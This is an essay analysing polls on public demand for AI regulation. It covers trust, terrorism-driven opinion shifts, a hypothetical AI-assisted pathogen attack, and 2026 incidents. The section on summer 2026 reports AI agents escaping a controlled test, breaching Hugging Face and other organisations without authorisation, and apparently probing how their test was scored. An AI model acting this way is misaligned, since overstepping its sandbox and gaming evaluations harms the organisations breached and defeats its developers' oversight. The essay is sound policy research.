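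Human oversight came last among the ten requirements, although human control had been the clear favourite in Germany. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the German respondents had to choose one priority, while participants in the later study could rate everything as important. Only about half a point separated the highest-rated requirement from the lowest.

These results fit poorly with the premise that a hazard's qualities predict how much regulation people demand. They support the concern that those qualities might predict demand much less well within a single technology. Participants apparently wanted some regulation because a system used AI, and what the system did mattered less.

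Most people already want rules even for a program that summarises books, so an incident is more likely to change their answers to questions about stronger measures, such as slowing AI development or banning the most advanced systems.

### Who wants stricter rules for AI

Support for regulation varies more between people than between AI systems, and perceived risk explains the differences between people better. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, and stronger among people who considered AI a high risk.

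Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which participants saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and picked the one they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Putting safety first instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other differences.

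The preference for safety was especially strong among people who thought that AI was risky, that its effects on society were unpredictable, or that it would affect them personally. The unpredictability result is the closest these studies of AI come to testing unknown risk, and it is in the direction the psychometric paradigm predicts. But the researchers randomised the proposals, not people's beliefs about AI, so people who find AI unpredictable may also differ from others in ways that could explain their stronger preference for safety.

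The participants considered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and preferred safety about equally in all three, although AI weapons presumably evoke much more dread than office software. The particular use of AI also mattered surprisingly little in the study of the 48 systems.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023, with questions about stronger measures: slowing AI development and banning certain kinds of advanced AI, such as systems more intelligent than humans. Four items measured perceived risk, including whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent personally.

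Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for slowing AI development and for bans. Among people with the same trust and demographics, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing development and 0.59 more for bans. Demographics and exposure to AI explained only 6 to 8% of the variance in support. Adding trust raised this to 20 to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

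Sjöberg's complaint that most of the variance in policy attitudes is unexplained still holds, since the figure here is 54%, but perceived risk does not seem a weak predictor of what individuals want. A better objection is that some of the questions overlap. For example, someone who thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity is already close to agreeing that nobody should build AI more intelligent than humans.

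These surveys measure perceived risk, not dread or novelty. They support the last step of the psychometric argument, that seeing AI as risky leads people to want it restricted, but they don't show what makes people see it as risky.

### Trust

People may want rules for a technology because they distrust those in charge of it. Sjöberg thinks that researchers have exaggerated the importance of trust in these people, which he calls social trust, and that trust in science matters much more. For example, someone can believe that an AI company's engineers are honest and careful, and still doubt that anybody understands AI well enough to know what an agent will do next.

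The surveys of AI mostly measure social trust. In the study by Bullock and colleagues, its effects were much smaller than that of perceived risk:

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI development | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

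The signs mostly make sense. People who trust AI companies see less need for the state to slow them down, and people who trust the government expect its rules to work.

However, the result for government is more fragile than it looks. Before adjustment for other factors, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI development (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and the positive effect appears only among people with the same level of trust in companies and in AI. Two of the three questions behind the measure also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is a belief about competence. On the only question that asked directly about trust in governments, people with more trust were less supportive of slowing AI development (−0.28) and of bans (−0.20).

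Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology companies. They asked whether AI requires regulation at all, whereas Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing and banning it. Perhaps people want some rules even for a company they trust, but want to stop its work only if they distrust it. The surveys took place more than two years apart and mostly in different countries, so the difference in results may have other explanations.

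A poll from September 2026 also suggests that people can want AI regulated without distrusting the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. On trust in the leaders of AI companies, 74% had little or none, 24% had some or a lot, and 2% gave no answer. Even if everyone who distrusted the leaders or gave no answer supported the standards, they would add up to 76%. The other 10 percentage points must come from people who trust the leaders, so at least four in ten of them support the standards.

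Trust can also depend on whether anyone will have to answer for a mistake. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, analysed a survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries from November 2019, three years before ChatGPT. About 39% worried that AI could lead to situations with "nobody to complain to" if something went wrong. This worry was associated with a preference for government regulation but not for industry self-regulation. Worry about unclear responsibility, for example after an accident with a self-driving car, could be associated with either preference.

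The data are too old to show what Europeans want now, but they suggest why an incident with an AI agent might raise demand for government rules even among people who trust the developer's intentions. If an agent acts without instructions and nobody is accountable for what it does, the developer's good intentions do little to help the people it harms.

### People who misuse AI and AI that acts alone

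Two American polls from September 2026 included questions about the difference between people who use AI to cause harm and AI that causes harm by itself.

A Quinnipiac University poll asked adults whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Of the respondents, 52% chose people and 33% chose agents, while 2% volunteered that they expected no harm and 12% had no opinion. Quinnipiac published the results on 30 September, after a summer of news about AI agents acting without authorisation, so we can't attribute the lower figure for agents to people never having heard of them.

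Respondents had to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents, so someone who is terrified of both but slightly more afraid of misuse counts only towards the 52% who chose misuse. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, more than twice the share who chose autonomous agents as their greater concern.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September that avoids this problem. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. The order is the same as in the other poll, but worry about AI acting alone is clearly a majority concern.

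The German ratings from 2024 were in the same order, with a risk rating of 68.4 for misuse by criminals and 57.2 for loss of human control. In all three surveys, which covered two countries and used different questions, people worried more about human misuse than about loss of control.

One wouldn't predict this from novelty, since crime is far more familiar than a machine that nobody controls. It fits the research on intent better, but likelihood could also explain it, because the Germans thought criminal misuse much more likely (67.7) than loss of control (18.1). Likelihood was a poor guide to risk across all 71 statements, but it may still matter in this comparison. American views of what is likely may also have changed by September 2026.

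The order also doesn't show how people would react to each kind of AI incident. "People using AI to do harm" covers terrorists and hackers, and some respondents may have thought of fraudsters, employers or governments. Because the poll combines them all, it can't show whether an AI-assisted biological attack would alarm people more than a cyberattack, or whether either would alarm them more than an AI agent acting on its own.

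None of the three surveys held the amount of damage constant, either. A respondent who compares a terrorist attack that kills thousands with an agent that leaks some files is comparing the size of the disasters as well as their causes, and might answer differently if both killed the same number of people. The questions were also about worry, so demand for rules on AI developers could follow a different order.

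## Terrorism assisted by AI

Suppose a group releases a pathogen that kills 200 people, and three weeks later investigators announce that an AI system helped the group prepare. Pollsters have had no such attack to ask about, so predictions of the public's reaction have to rely on how people rate terrorism as a hazard, how opinion changed after other attacks, and what people already want from AI companies.

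### How people rate terrorism and biological attacks

The 1978 study didn't cover terrorism, but later researchers have asked similar questions about it. In *Terrorism in Australia*, Sargent and Brooks (2010) asked 340 people at a shopping centre in Western Australia to rate terrorism and four of the 81 hazards on the map. They cite Clinton Jenkin's *Risk Perception and Terrorism* (2006), among other works, for the view that people respond to a threat according to how they perceive it, whether or not it is real.

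Of the five hazards, terrorism ranked first on the question about dread itself. On the overall dread scale it came a close second to burning coal (2.36 against 2.30, where lower scores mean more dread), perhaps because respondents worried more about what coal would do to future generations. Its middle ranking for familiarity means little, because there were only five hazards and the familiarity questions had a reliability of just 0.38, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. Many of the people the researchers approached thought of terrorism as something that happened "over there", so they could dread it even if they didn't expect it to happen.

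Mumpower, Shi and colleagues (2013) came closer to measuring demand for action in *Psychometric and Demographic Predictors of the Perceived Risk of Terrorist Threats*. In a 2009 telephone survey, they asked 924 American adults about a poisoned water supply, a small nuclear device in a major city, an airliner attack like those of September 11, and a bomb in a place such as a building or train. Respondents saw the most risk in the bomb but were willing to pay the most to deal with the nuclear device.

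The number of people a threat would affect helps explain the difference. For each of the four threats, respondents who expected more people to be affected were willing to pay more, even when they saw the same overall risk. How well respondents thought a threat was understood predicted perceived risk for only one threat and willingness to pay for two. These analyses compared individual respondents, so their results can't come from averaging, whereas results in the classic studies can.

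*Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) found that after September 2001, almost as many Americans were very or somewhat concerned about an attack with biological or chemical weapons (84%) as about another terrorist attack of any kind (86%). The anthrax letters were in the news that autumn, which may have raised the 84% figure. Fear of terrorism also persists in quieter times. Snook, Fodeman and colleagues (2025) cite Gallup figures from 2023 in which more than 40% of Americans feared becoming victims, although the objective risk was very low.

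With this evidence, one can place the pathogen attack on each quality:

| Quality | Probable position | What the placement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Very high | Ratings of terrorism, and the theme park experiment, in which anthrax alarmed students more than a bomb |
| Catastrophic potential | High, without a clear upper limit | Ratings of other mass attacks; the lack of a limit is an inference |
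| Novelty | A familiar aim with a new means | Weak ratings of terrorism; AI's contribution to novelty is an inference |
| Involuntariness | Very high | Inference, since the victims didn't choose the risk |
| Intent | Deliberate | The facts of the case, not a rating |

Catastrophic potential probably matters more here than the death toll. When a plane crashes, investigators know within days how many people died. After a pathogen attack, people may wonder whether the disease will spread and whether the group has more of it. If AI made the attack possible, they may also wonder how many other groups could now do the same, and so see the 200 deaths as the first of many.

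Novelty is the hardest quality to rate. An attack with an engineered pathogen could seem familiar, like the nerve gas accidents on the map of 81 hazards, if people think of it mainly as a poisoning, or unfamiliar, like DNA technology, if they think of it mainly as biotechnology.

### Threat and anxiety after September 2001

Ratings of a hazard don't show what people will ask for after an attack. To study this, Huddy and colleagues interviewed 1,549 Americans between October 2001 and March 2002. They distinguished perceived threat, mainly concern that terrorists would attack the country again, from anxiety, mainly how often people felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened. Most people perceived a threat, but only 18% said the September 11 attacks had shaken their sense of safety a great deal.

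The two reactions were linked differently to support for policy. The table shows support for five measures. Its last two columns give the estimated change in the probability of support, in percentage points, as each reaction goes from low (5th percentile) to high (95th) and everything else stays the same.

| Measure | Overall support | Higher perceived threat | Higher anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| National identity card | 56% | +24 | +9 (not significant) |
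| Monitoring ordinary Americans' calls and emails | 31% | +16 | +7 (not significant) |
| Tighter restrictions on visas | 85% | +19 | −5 (not significant) |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | 29% | +23 | +1 (not significant) |
| More military action, even with significant American casualties | 72% | +21 | −14 |

Huddy and colleagues expected anxious people to be more supportive of domestic security measures, which promised protection at little personal risk. They found no clear sign of this and concluded that anxiety makes people avoid danger without making them ask for precautions.

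If Americans react to the pathogen attack as they did in 2001, their demand for rules requiring AI companies to test their systems before release will depend less on how frightened they feel than on whether they expect another attack. An official who says that the AI system has since been fixed might therefore reduce demand for regulation even if people are still badly frightened.

These percentages compare different people, so they don't show how much the attacks changed anyone's views. People who already favoured a strong state might also have been quicker to see a threat. *Bridging Partisan Divisions over Antiterrorism Policies*, an American experiment, gives better evidence of cause and effect. Reducing perceived threat substantially lowered support for antiterrorism policies, mainly among Democrats who thought another attack was likely. But even together with anxiety, politics and demographics,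 perceived threat accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in support for the identity card and for monitoring calls and emails.

### How long opinion stays changed

Fear of terrorism rises within days of an attack. In the British Election Study's monthly surveys, the share of people who thought the risk was getting worse rose from about 52% to more than 75% just after three deadly attacks: the London bombings of July 2005, the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013. The increase lasted at least four months after the London bombings, but mostly faded within a month after the other two attacks, which had far fewer victims. Three foiled attacks on aircraft also raised concern, but by about 40% less than the deadly attacks did in the first week, and the effect soon disappeared.

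Demand for tougher measures can rise more slowly than fear. In *Wait and see?*, Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2021) compared answers to the British Social Attitudes Survey from before and after the London bombings, which happened while the survey was in progress. Approval of limits on privacy and legal rights didn't change in the first week. It surged over the following weeks, then settled at a higher level than before the bombings. In the published version, Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2023) suggest that the media may have caused the shift.

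If the public waits to see what an attack means before deciding what to ask for, the timing of the announcement about AI could matter a great deal. People might still be making up their minds three weeks after the attack, but within a year they might already have settled on other remedies.

Americans' demand for security measures also outlasted some of their fear. Huddy and colleagues found that perceived threat and anxiety fell fairly quickly until the new year and then levelled off. Support for national security policies had not declined when their survey ended in early March 2002, less than six months after the attacks.

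Other European research has found smaller or shorter effects. *Effect of terrorist attacks on attitudes and its duration* uses surveys from 30 European democracies between 2002 and 2017. Attacks made people less happy and less satisfied with their lives, but didn't change their attitudes to government, institutions or immigrants, and the effects all disappeared in less than two weeks. According to the policy briefing *How Rational Is the Response of Individuals to the Threat of Terrorism*, a single attack makes Europeans more willing to give up civil liberties for security, but this willingness falls back towards its earlier level within a few months.

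These results are compatible because trust in institutions and approval of phone tapping are different attitudes, and an average over many attacks includes some that people in most of the country barely noticed. The London bombings were much larger than most attacks, yet killed far fewer than 200 people. A pathogen attack on the scale imagined here would therefore be more likely to have a lasting effect, especially if new infections or revelations kept it in the news.

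Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* reviewed about 325 studies of more than 400,000 respondents and found a small but significant association between terrorism and hostility to outsiders, conservatism and support for those in power. The association was stronger in studies from the United States and Israel, in studies of Islamist violence, and in studies that surveyed people only once. The American results from 2001 are therefore probably near the top of the range.

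The public doesn't necessarily react less to terrorist attacks when they are repeated. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2022), in *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes*, used answers from a popular British website that compares voters' opinions with the parties' positions. Support for restrictive security measures rose after the London Bridge attack of 2017 and again after another attack there in 2019.

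### Terrorists, laboratories or AI companies

People could respond to the pathogen attack by asking for action against terrorists, tighter controls on laboratories and materials, or rules on AI developers.

The strongest evidence is for public demand for action against terrorists. After September 2001, large majorities of Americans backed military action and tighter visa restrictions, though slightly less than half wanted more intensive security checks for Arabs applying to enter the country than for other applicants. *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* (2025) reports three experiments with 2,395 people in which anger was the main cause of changes in attitude after terrorism, and the changes were fairly narrow. People may direct their anger at the group that released the pathogen and not at the software the group used.

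A single poll can exaggerate how much an attack changed public opinion. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, reports that 91% of Germans supported "appropriate security measures" after the Paris attacks of 2015. Few people would oppose measures described as appropriate, and many of the 91% probably already wanted more police before the attacks.

None of this research measured support for controls on laboratories and materials, which seem an obvious thing to want because a pathogen has to come from somewhere. The attack would also be a disease outbreak, and outbreaks can quickly make people accept rules they would otherwise dislike. The Loop's *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic* reports that in mid-March 2020, 66% of French people opposed using mobile phones to track infected people. Opposition fell to 46% a week later and to 38% within another few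 weeks. The pandemic was a much larger event than this attack, but this 28-percentage-point fall is far bigger than most shifts in opinion after terrorism.

Rules on AI developers are already popular. The AI Policy Institute, which studies and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). One question offered two policies. The first would require companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including ones to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons. The second would impose no such rules and make users solely responsible for illegal activity. Respondents preferred the first by 78% to 8%, with 14% unsure.

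This survey offers some of the most direct evidence on whether people still want rules for AI developers when they can blame a criminal for the harm. Before any attack, 78% did. But the question also mentioned safeguards against AI escaping human control, so it is unclear how many of them were thinking of bioweapons. The sample came from opt-in online panels.

With support already at 78%, an attack would probably raise it only a little, as a rough calculation suggests. Attacks by Islamist extremists in Western countries have moved political attitudes by an average of about 0.16 standard deviations, and a few of the most notorious by roughly twice that. Suppose that opinion on a rule follows a bell curve and that people say yes if they are above some point on it. Support would then change as follows:

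| Support before the attack | After a shift of 0.16 | After a shift of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 82% | 86% |
| 50% | 56% | 62% |
| 21% | 26% | 31% |

The shifts are in attitudes to security, immigrants and the nation, so they may be a poor guide to attitudes to AI. But the arithmetic shows that even a historic attack might barely change the results of a poll about basic safeguards, because nearly everyone who could be persuaded already supports them.

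Opinion on bans has more room to change, though how much depends on the alternative. In the same survey, 21% chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's when the other option was mandatory safeguards (66%), but 63% chose the ban when the other option was no regulation. Common Dreams, an American news site, reports a Data for Progress poll in which 68% of likely voters backed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human cognition, together with a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator exists. Greg Casar, one of the two politicians proposing this, argued that relying on the AI company Anthropic to stop its own users from creating bioweapons showed how urgent regulation was.

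A ban on superintelligence might do little to prevent another AI-assisted attack, since an AI system could help terrorists without being smarter than every human. But after an attack, people may support whatever AI measure is proposed, and their demands may depend as much on which bills are already in the news as on how the attack happened.

If people trust their government more after a terrorist attack, they may be more willing to let it regulate AI. But Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, concluded that much of the European evidence for this rise in trust came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

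### If the facts of the attack were different

"An AI system helped" could mean almost anything. One way to make it precise is to compare the group's chance of success without AI, p<sub>0</sub>, with its chance with AI, p<sub>1</sub>. The share of the attack's risk that AI accounts for is

1 − p<sub>0</sub>/p<sub>1</sub>

If the group had a 40% chance of success without AI and a 50% chance with it, AI's share of the 200 deaths is 20%, or 40 deaths. If its chance without AI was only 1%, AI's share is 98%, or 196 deaths. In the first version, AI slightly helped a group that was already dangerous, while in the second it made a group dangerous that would almost certainly have failed without it. The second version is a much stronger warning about the future because other groups like that may exist.

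Investigators would rarely know p<sub>0</sub>. The company might insist that the group could have found the same information in a library, and outside scientists might disagree. If Kasperson and colleagues are right that public disputes among experts make people doubt that anyone understands a hazard, even marginal help from an AI could cause considerable alarm.

Who ran the model also affects what regulation people can demand. If the group used a company's service, the company could in principle have noticed the requests, refused them and closed the account. People could then point to the company's failure and ask for a remedy. If the developer had instead published the model for anyone to download, the group could have run it on its own computers with nobody watching, and no company could withdraw the copies.

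An attack using an openly downloadable model could raise or lower demand for regulation. Some people would want to prohibit the release of such models, and might be angrier with a developer who deliberately gave up control of one. Others might decide that it was too late, as respondents may have done when they gave the meteorite strike a low score for effort at prevention. The AI Policy Institute's question about safeguards concerned companies' most advanced models and didn't distinguish open ones.

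Suppose a researcher had warned the company three months before the attack that its model would help with such requests, and the company had done nothing. This probably matters more for blame than either of the other changes, because it adds a second human decision. People blame those who fail to foresee a harm they should have foreseen, and this company had been told about it. A warning would also affect which rules people asked for. Testing before release would seem irrelevant if the company already knew about the problem. A duty to act on warnings, or the prosecution of executives, would fit better.

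If the researcher had also warned the government, some of the anger would go to officials. People might then want an independent regulator, or conclude that no regulator would have acted.

### Why demand for AI rules could be highest

There is a good argument that the pathogen attack would produce more demand for AI rules than a rogue-agent incident or an AI-enabled cyberattack, because it is at once deliberate, frightening and potentially unlimited, and its victims have no choice. A cyberattack or an agent's unauthorised actions might have some of these qualities, but many such incidents kill nobody. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more Americans were also worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents doing so.

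Governments can arrest every member of the group behind the attack without removing the AI system that helped it. Anyone who believes the system made the difference therefore has a reason to expect another attack. After the September 2001 attacks, perceived threat had the clearest link with support for domestic security measures, including an identity card that would have burdened the survey respondents themselves. Rules for a few AI companies seem to burden ordinary voters much less.

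Most American voters already want safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons, and an attack would give them a reason to care much more about them. Yes-or-no polls would not show this change, because someone who mildly favoured safeguards before the attack and strongly favoured them afterwards would give the same answer both times.

### Why AI could drop out of the story

One can also argue that most people would soon remember the event as a terrorist attack in which AI was a detail. For the first three weeks, before anyone mentioned AI, the news would be about the victims, the disease and the hunt for the group. By the time AI's role was announced, many people would have decided whom to blame. They would know the group's name and cause, and perhaps have seen a photograph of its leader, whereas the AI system's part would be a set of text exchanges that officials might refuse to publish for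 fear of helping other attackers.

AI would also be only one of several explanations for the attack. The group needed money, materials and somewhere to work. The intelligence services may have missed it, and hospitals may have been slow to recognise the disease. Experts on each failure would call for their own reforms. If AI's help was marginal, these other failures would deserve more attention.

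Anger after terrorism produces fairly narrow changes, and security agencies offer an immediate outlet for it. If the attackers belonged to a group the public already feared, the debate could turn to immigration or war within days. Godefroidt finds that Islamist violence has stronger effects on attitudes, which suggests this turn is more likely with some attackers than with others. If the attackers belonged to an obscure domestic group, journalists might spend more time on how it managed to do so much harm.

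The argument that the public would forget AI's part in an attack is persuasive when AI's help was marginal, the model was openly downloadable and nobody could have acted on a warning. It is much weaker when the help was decisive and a company had ignored a warning, because prosecutors, victims' families and journalists would have reasons to keep the company in the news. Even if the public did forget, many people could still want AI rules, since the 78% who chose mandatory safeguards in June 2026 did so without any such attack to remember.

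## AI agents acting without authorisation

An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers without being told to may hurt nobody, but research on perceived risk predicts a strong reaction. The failure is new, nobody seems to be in control of the agent, and people can identify a developer to blame. The incident should therefore have high signal potential, meaning that people take it as a warning of similar or worse incidents, and demand for regulation should rise by more than the damage would suggest.

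Incidents in which AI agents act without authorisation have already happened, unlike the imaginary pathogen attack. Several became public within a few months in 2026, while pollsters were regularly asking Americans about AI.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report on a poll. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably caused it.

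METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The test measured cyber skills, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was a rogue-agent incident and not an AI-enabled cyberattack.

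According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests. By early October, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) had reported that agents from major technology firms had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. OpenAI had also cancelled the October release of its newest model over safety concerns.

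Few people read technical reports, so most would have come across the story in a form like Pointer's, in which OpenAI's agents "broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face". This short version keeps the escape and the break-in, which should alarm people most, but it means less to someone who has never heard of Hugging Face.

### The same questions before and after

Surprisingly few pollsters asked the same question both before and after July.

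In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% did. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March.

Both questions are about harm. The best-matched question about regulation comes from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that two thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six percentage points from December 2025. Only 12% wanted less.

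| Pollster | Answer | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | +3 |
| Navigator Research | AI needs more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) | +6 |

In response to another Reuters/Ipsos question, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same share as a year earlier, in August 2025.

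Small changes like these can come from chance, because each poll reaches a different sample of people. If two independent polls have margins of error m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, the margin on the difference between them is

√(m<sub>1</sub>² + m<sub>2</sub>²)

Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had about the same margin, the margin on the change between them is 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of 3 points. If the August poll had a similar margin, the margin on the 3-point change is 4.2 points, so opinion may not have changed.

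Another weakness of the Reuters/Ipsos comparison is that its "before" figure is from August, when OpenAI had already acknowledged the Hugging Face attack. The comparison can therefore only measure the effect of later events.

### Opinion was already moving

Demand for regulation had been growing before the agents escaped. In a Quinnipiac University poll released in March 2026, 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

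*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, provides a later baseline. The center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, of whom 1,241 took part both times. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%, but the change wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2 points). Among the people who answered twice, the rise was 3.4 points, just short of significance.

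The second Annenberg survey ended on 19 July, one day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Some respondents may have heard in the survey's last few days that Hugging Face had been breached, but they couldn't have known about OpenAI's part in it. Both surveys therefore measured opinion before news coverage linked the incidents to AI agents.

These trends give a rough idea of what would have happened without any incidents. Quinnipiac's figures imply growth of about 0.45 points a month and Annenberg's about 0.6, or 4.5 to 6 points over the ten months between Navigator's two readings. Navigator found a rise of 6 points, so the trends could account for all of it. The incidents could still have added a few points, because the pollsters worded their questions differently and the monthly rates are uncertain.

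Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 53% in September 2026, but the whole rise had happened by March 2026. Someone who compared only the first and last of these polls could wrongly attribute it to the agents. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. That rise may not be due to the agents either, because the share was 40% in 2023, when no such incident was in the news.

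Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026, the weeks when the news broke. In the survey, 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The share who felt angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%, and angry people tend to want action. But about half the survey period came before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. Comparing people who answered in early July with those who answered at the end of the month would be a better test of the news's effect, similar to the comparison the London bombings made possible. It would still need care because the survey used a nonprobability sample, filling quotas from online volunteers instead of drawing people at random.

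### Three answers to nearly the same question

Matching the wording matters more than it might seem. In the second half of September, three polls asked Americans in different ways about the speed of AI development:

| Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI companies should slow down (47%) or stop until someone can evaluate safety (30%) | 77% |

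The AP-NORC figure comes from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

The highest and lowest figures are 22 points apart, although public opinion can't have changed that much in two weeks. Reuters/Ipsos let respondents say they weren't sure, and nearly a third did so or gave no answer. Quinnipiac offered four options, which may have led some people without a firm view to choose a moderate-sounding one.

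Comparisons with older polls carry the same risk. In July 2023, 72% of voters told YouGov they preferred to slow AI development, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The 55% from September 2026 is 17 points lower, probably because the two polls measured different things rather than because the wish to slow AI fell while agents were breaking into other companies' computers. The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution about AI, commissioned the earlier poll, and its respondents were voters, not all adults.

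YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September, reported rising concern rather than stability. In the poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. "Very serious" is a stricter test than "more harm than good", so concern might have deepened among people who were already worried without spreading to many others.

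### Why opinion hardly moved

One explanation is that people were worried long before any agent escaped. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity's future, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*. Two months later, 86% of voters in an AI Policy Institute poll believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

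On some questions, concern was already so high that it had little room to rise (a ceiling effect). In September, for example, 91% of respondents told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were very or somewhat important. But a ceiling effect is a poor explanation for the results of Quinnipiac's harm question, which started at 55%.

Annenberg's surveys show how much room there was. Between the two waves, opposition to new data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. This is a big change for four months. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier for terrorism, it corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. The same shift would have moved other answers as follows:

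| Answer | Starting share | After a shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good | 55% | 66% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 76% |
| AI companies should meet independent safety standards | 86% | 92% |

If the agents had affected opinion as much as whatever turned people against data centres, Quinnipiac would have found about 66% in September instead of 53%. Support for basic safety standards can already be so high that polls can't show a strong reaction, but the questions that pollsters repeated left plenty of room for one to show.

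High concern could also limit change because people learned nothing new from the incidents. Someone who already thinks that AI will escape human control has no reason to revise that opinion when an agent does so. This explanation is harder to rule out, since it predicts little movement from any starting point. But it assumes that people who tell a pollster that AI could cause a catastrophe actually expect one, and many may agree with such a statement without having given it much thought.

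Another possibility is that the incidents had no victims whom people could picture. Nobody died at Three Mile Island either, but families near the plant had reason to fear for themselves, while people who had never used Hugging Face had no such reason in July 2026.

Public opinion moves quickly when people feel the effects of something. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans were very concerned about gas and energy prices in early October, up from 43% in January, before the United States' military conflict with Iran. Data centres also affect people directly. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed having one in their own community, and 72% of these opponents gave electricity costs as one reason.

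Even people who mention runaway machines may care more about how AI will affect them personally. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver from Minnesota mentions the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on humans, but his main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job.

These comparisons fit the idea that victims matter, but they don't prove it, because fuel prices differ from rogue agents in almost every other way too. A proper test would compare people's reactions to two similar incidents with different results, such as an agent that copies a company's files and one that shuts down a hospital's computers.

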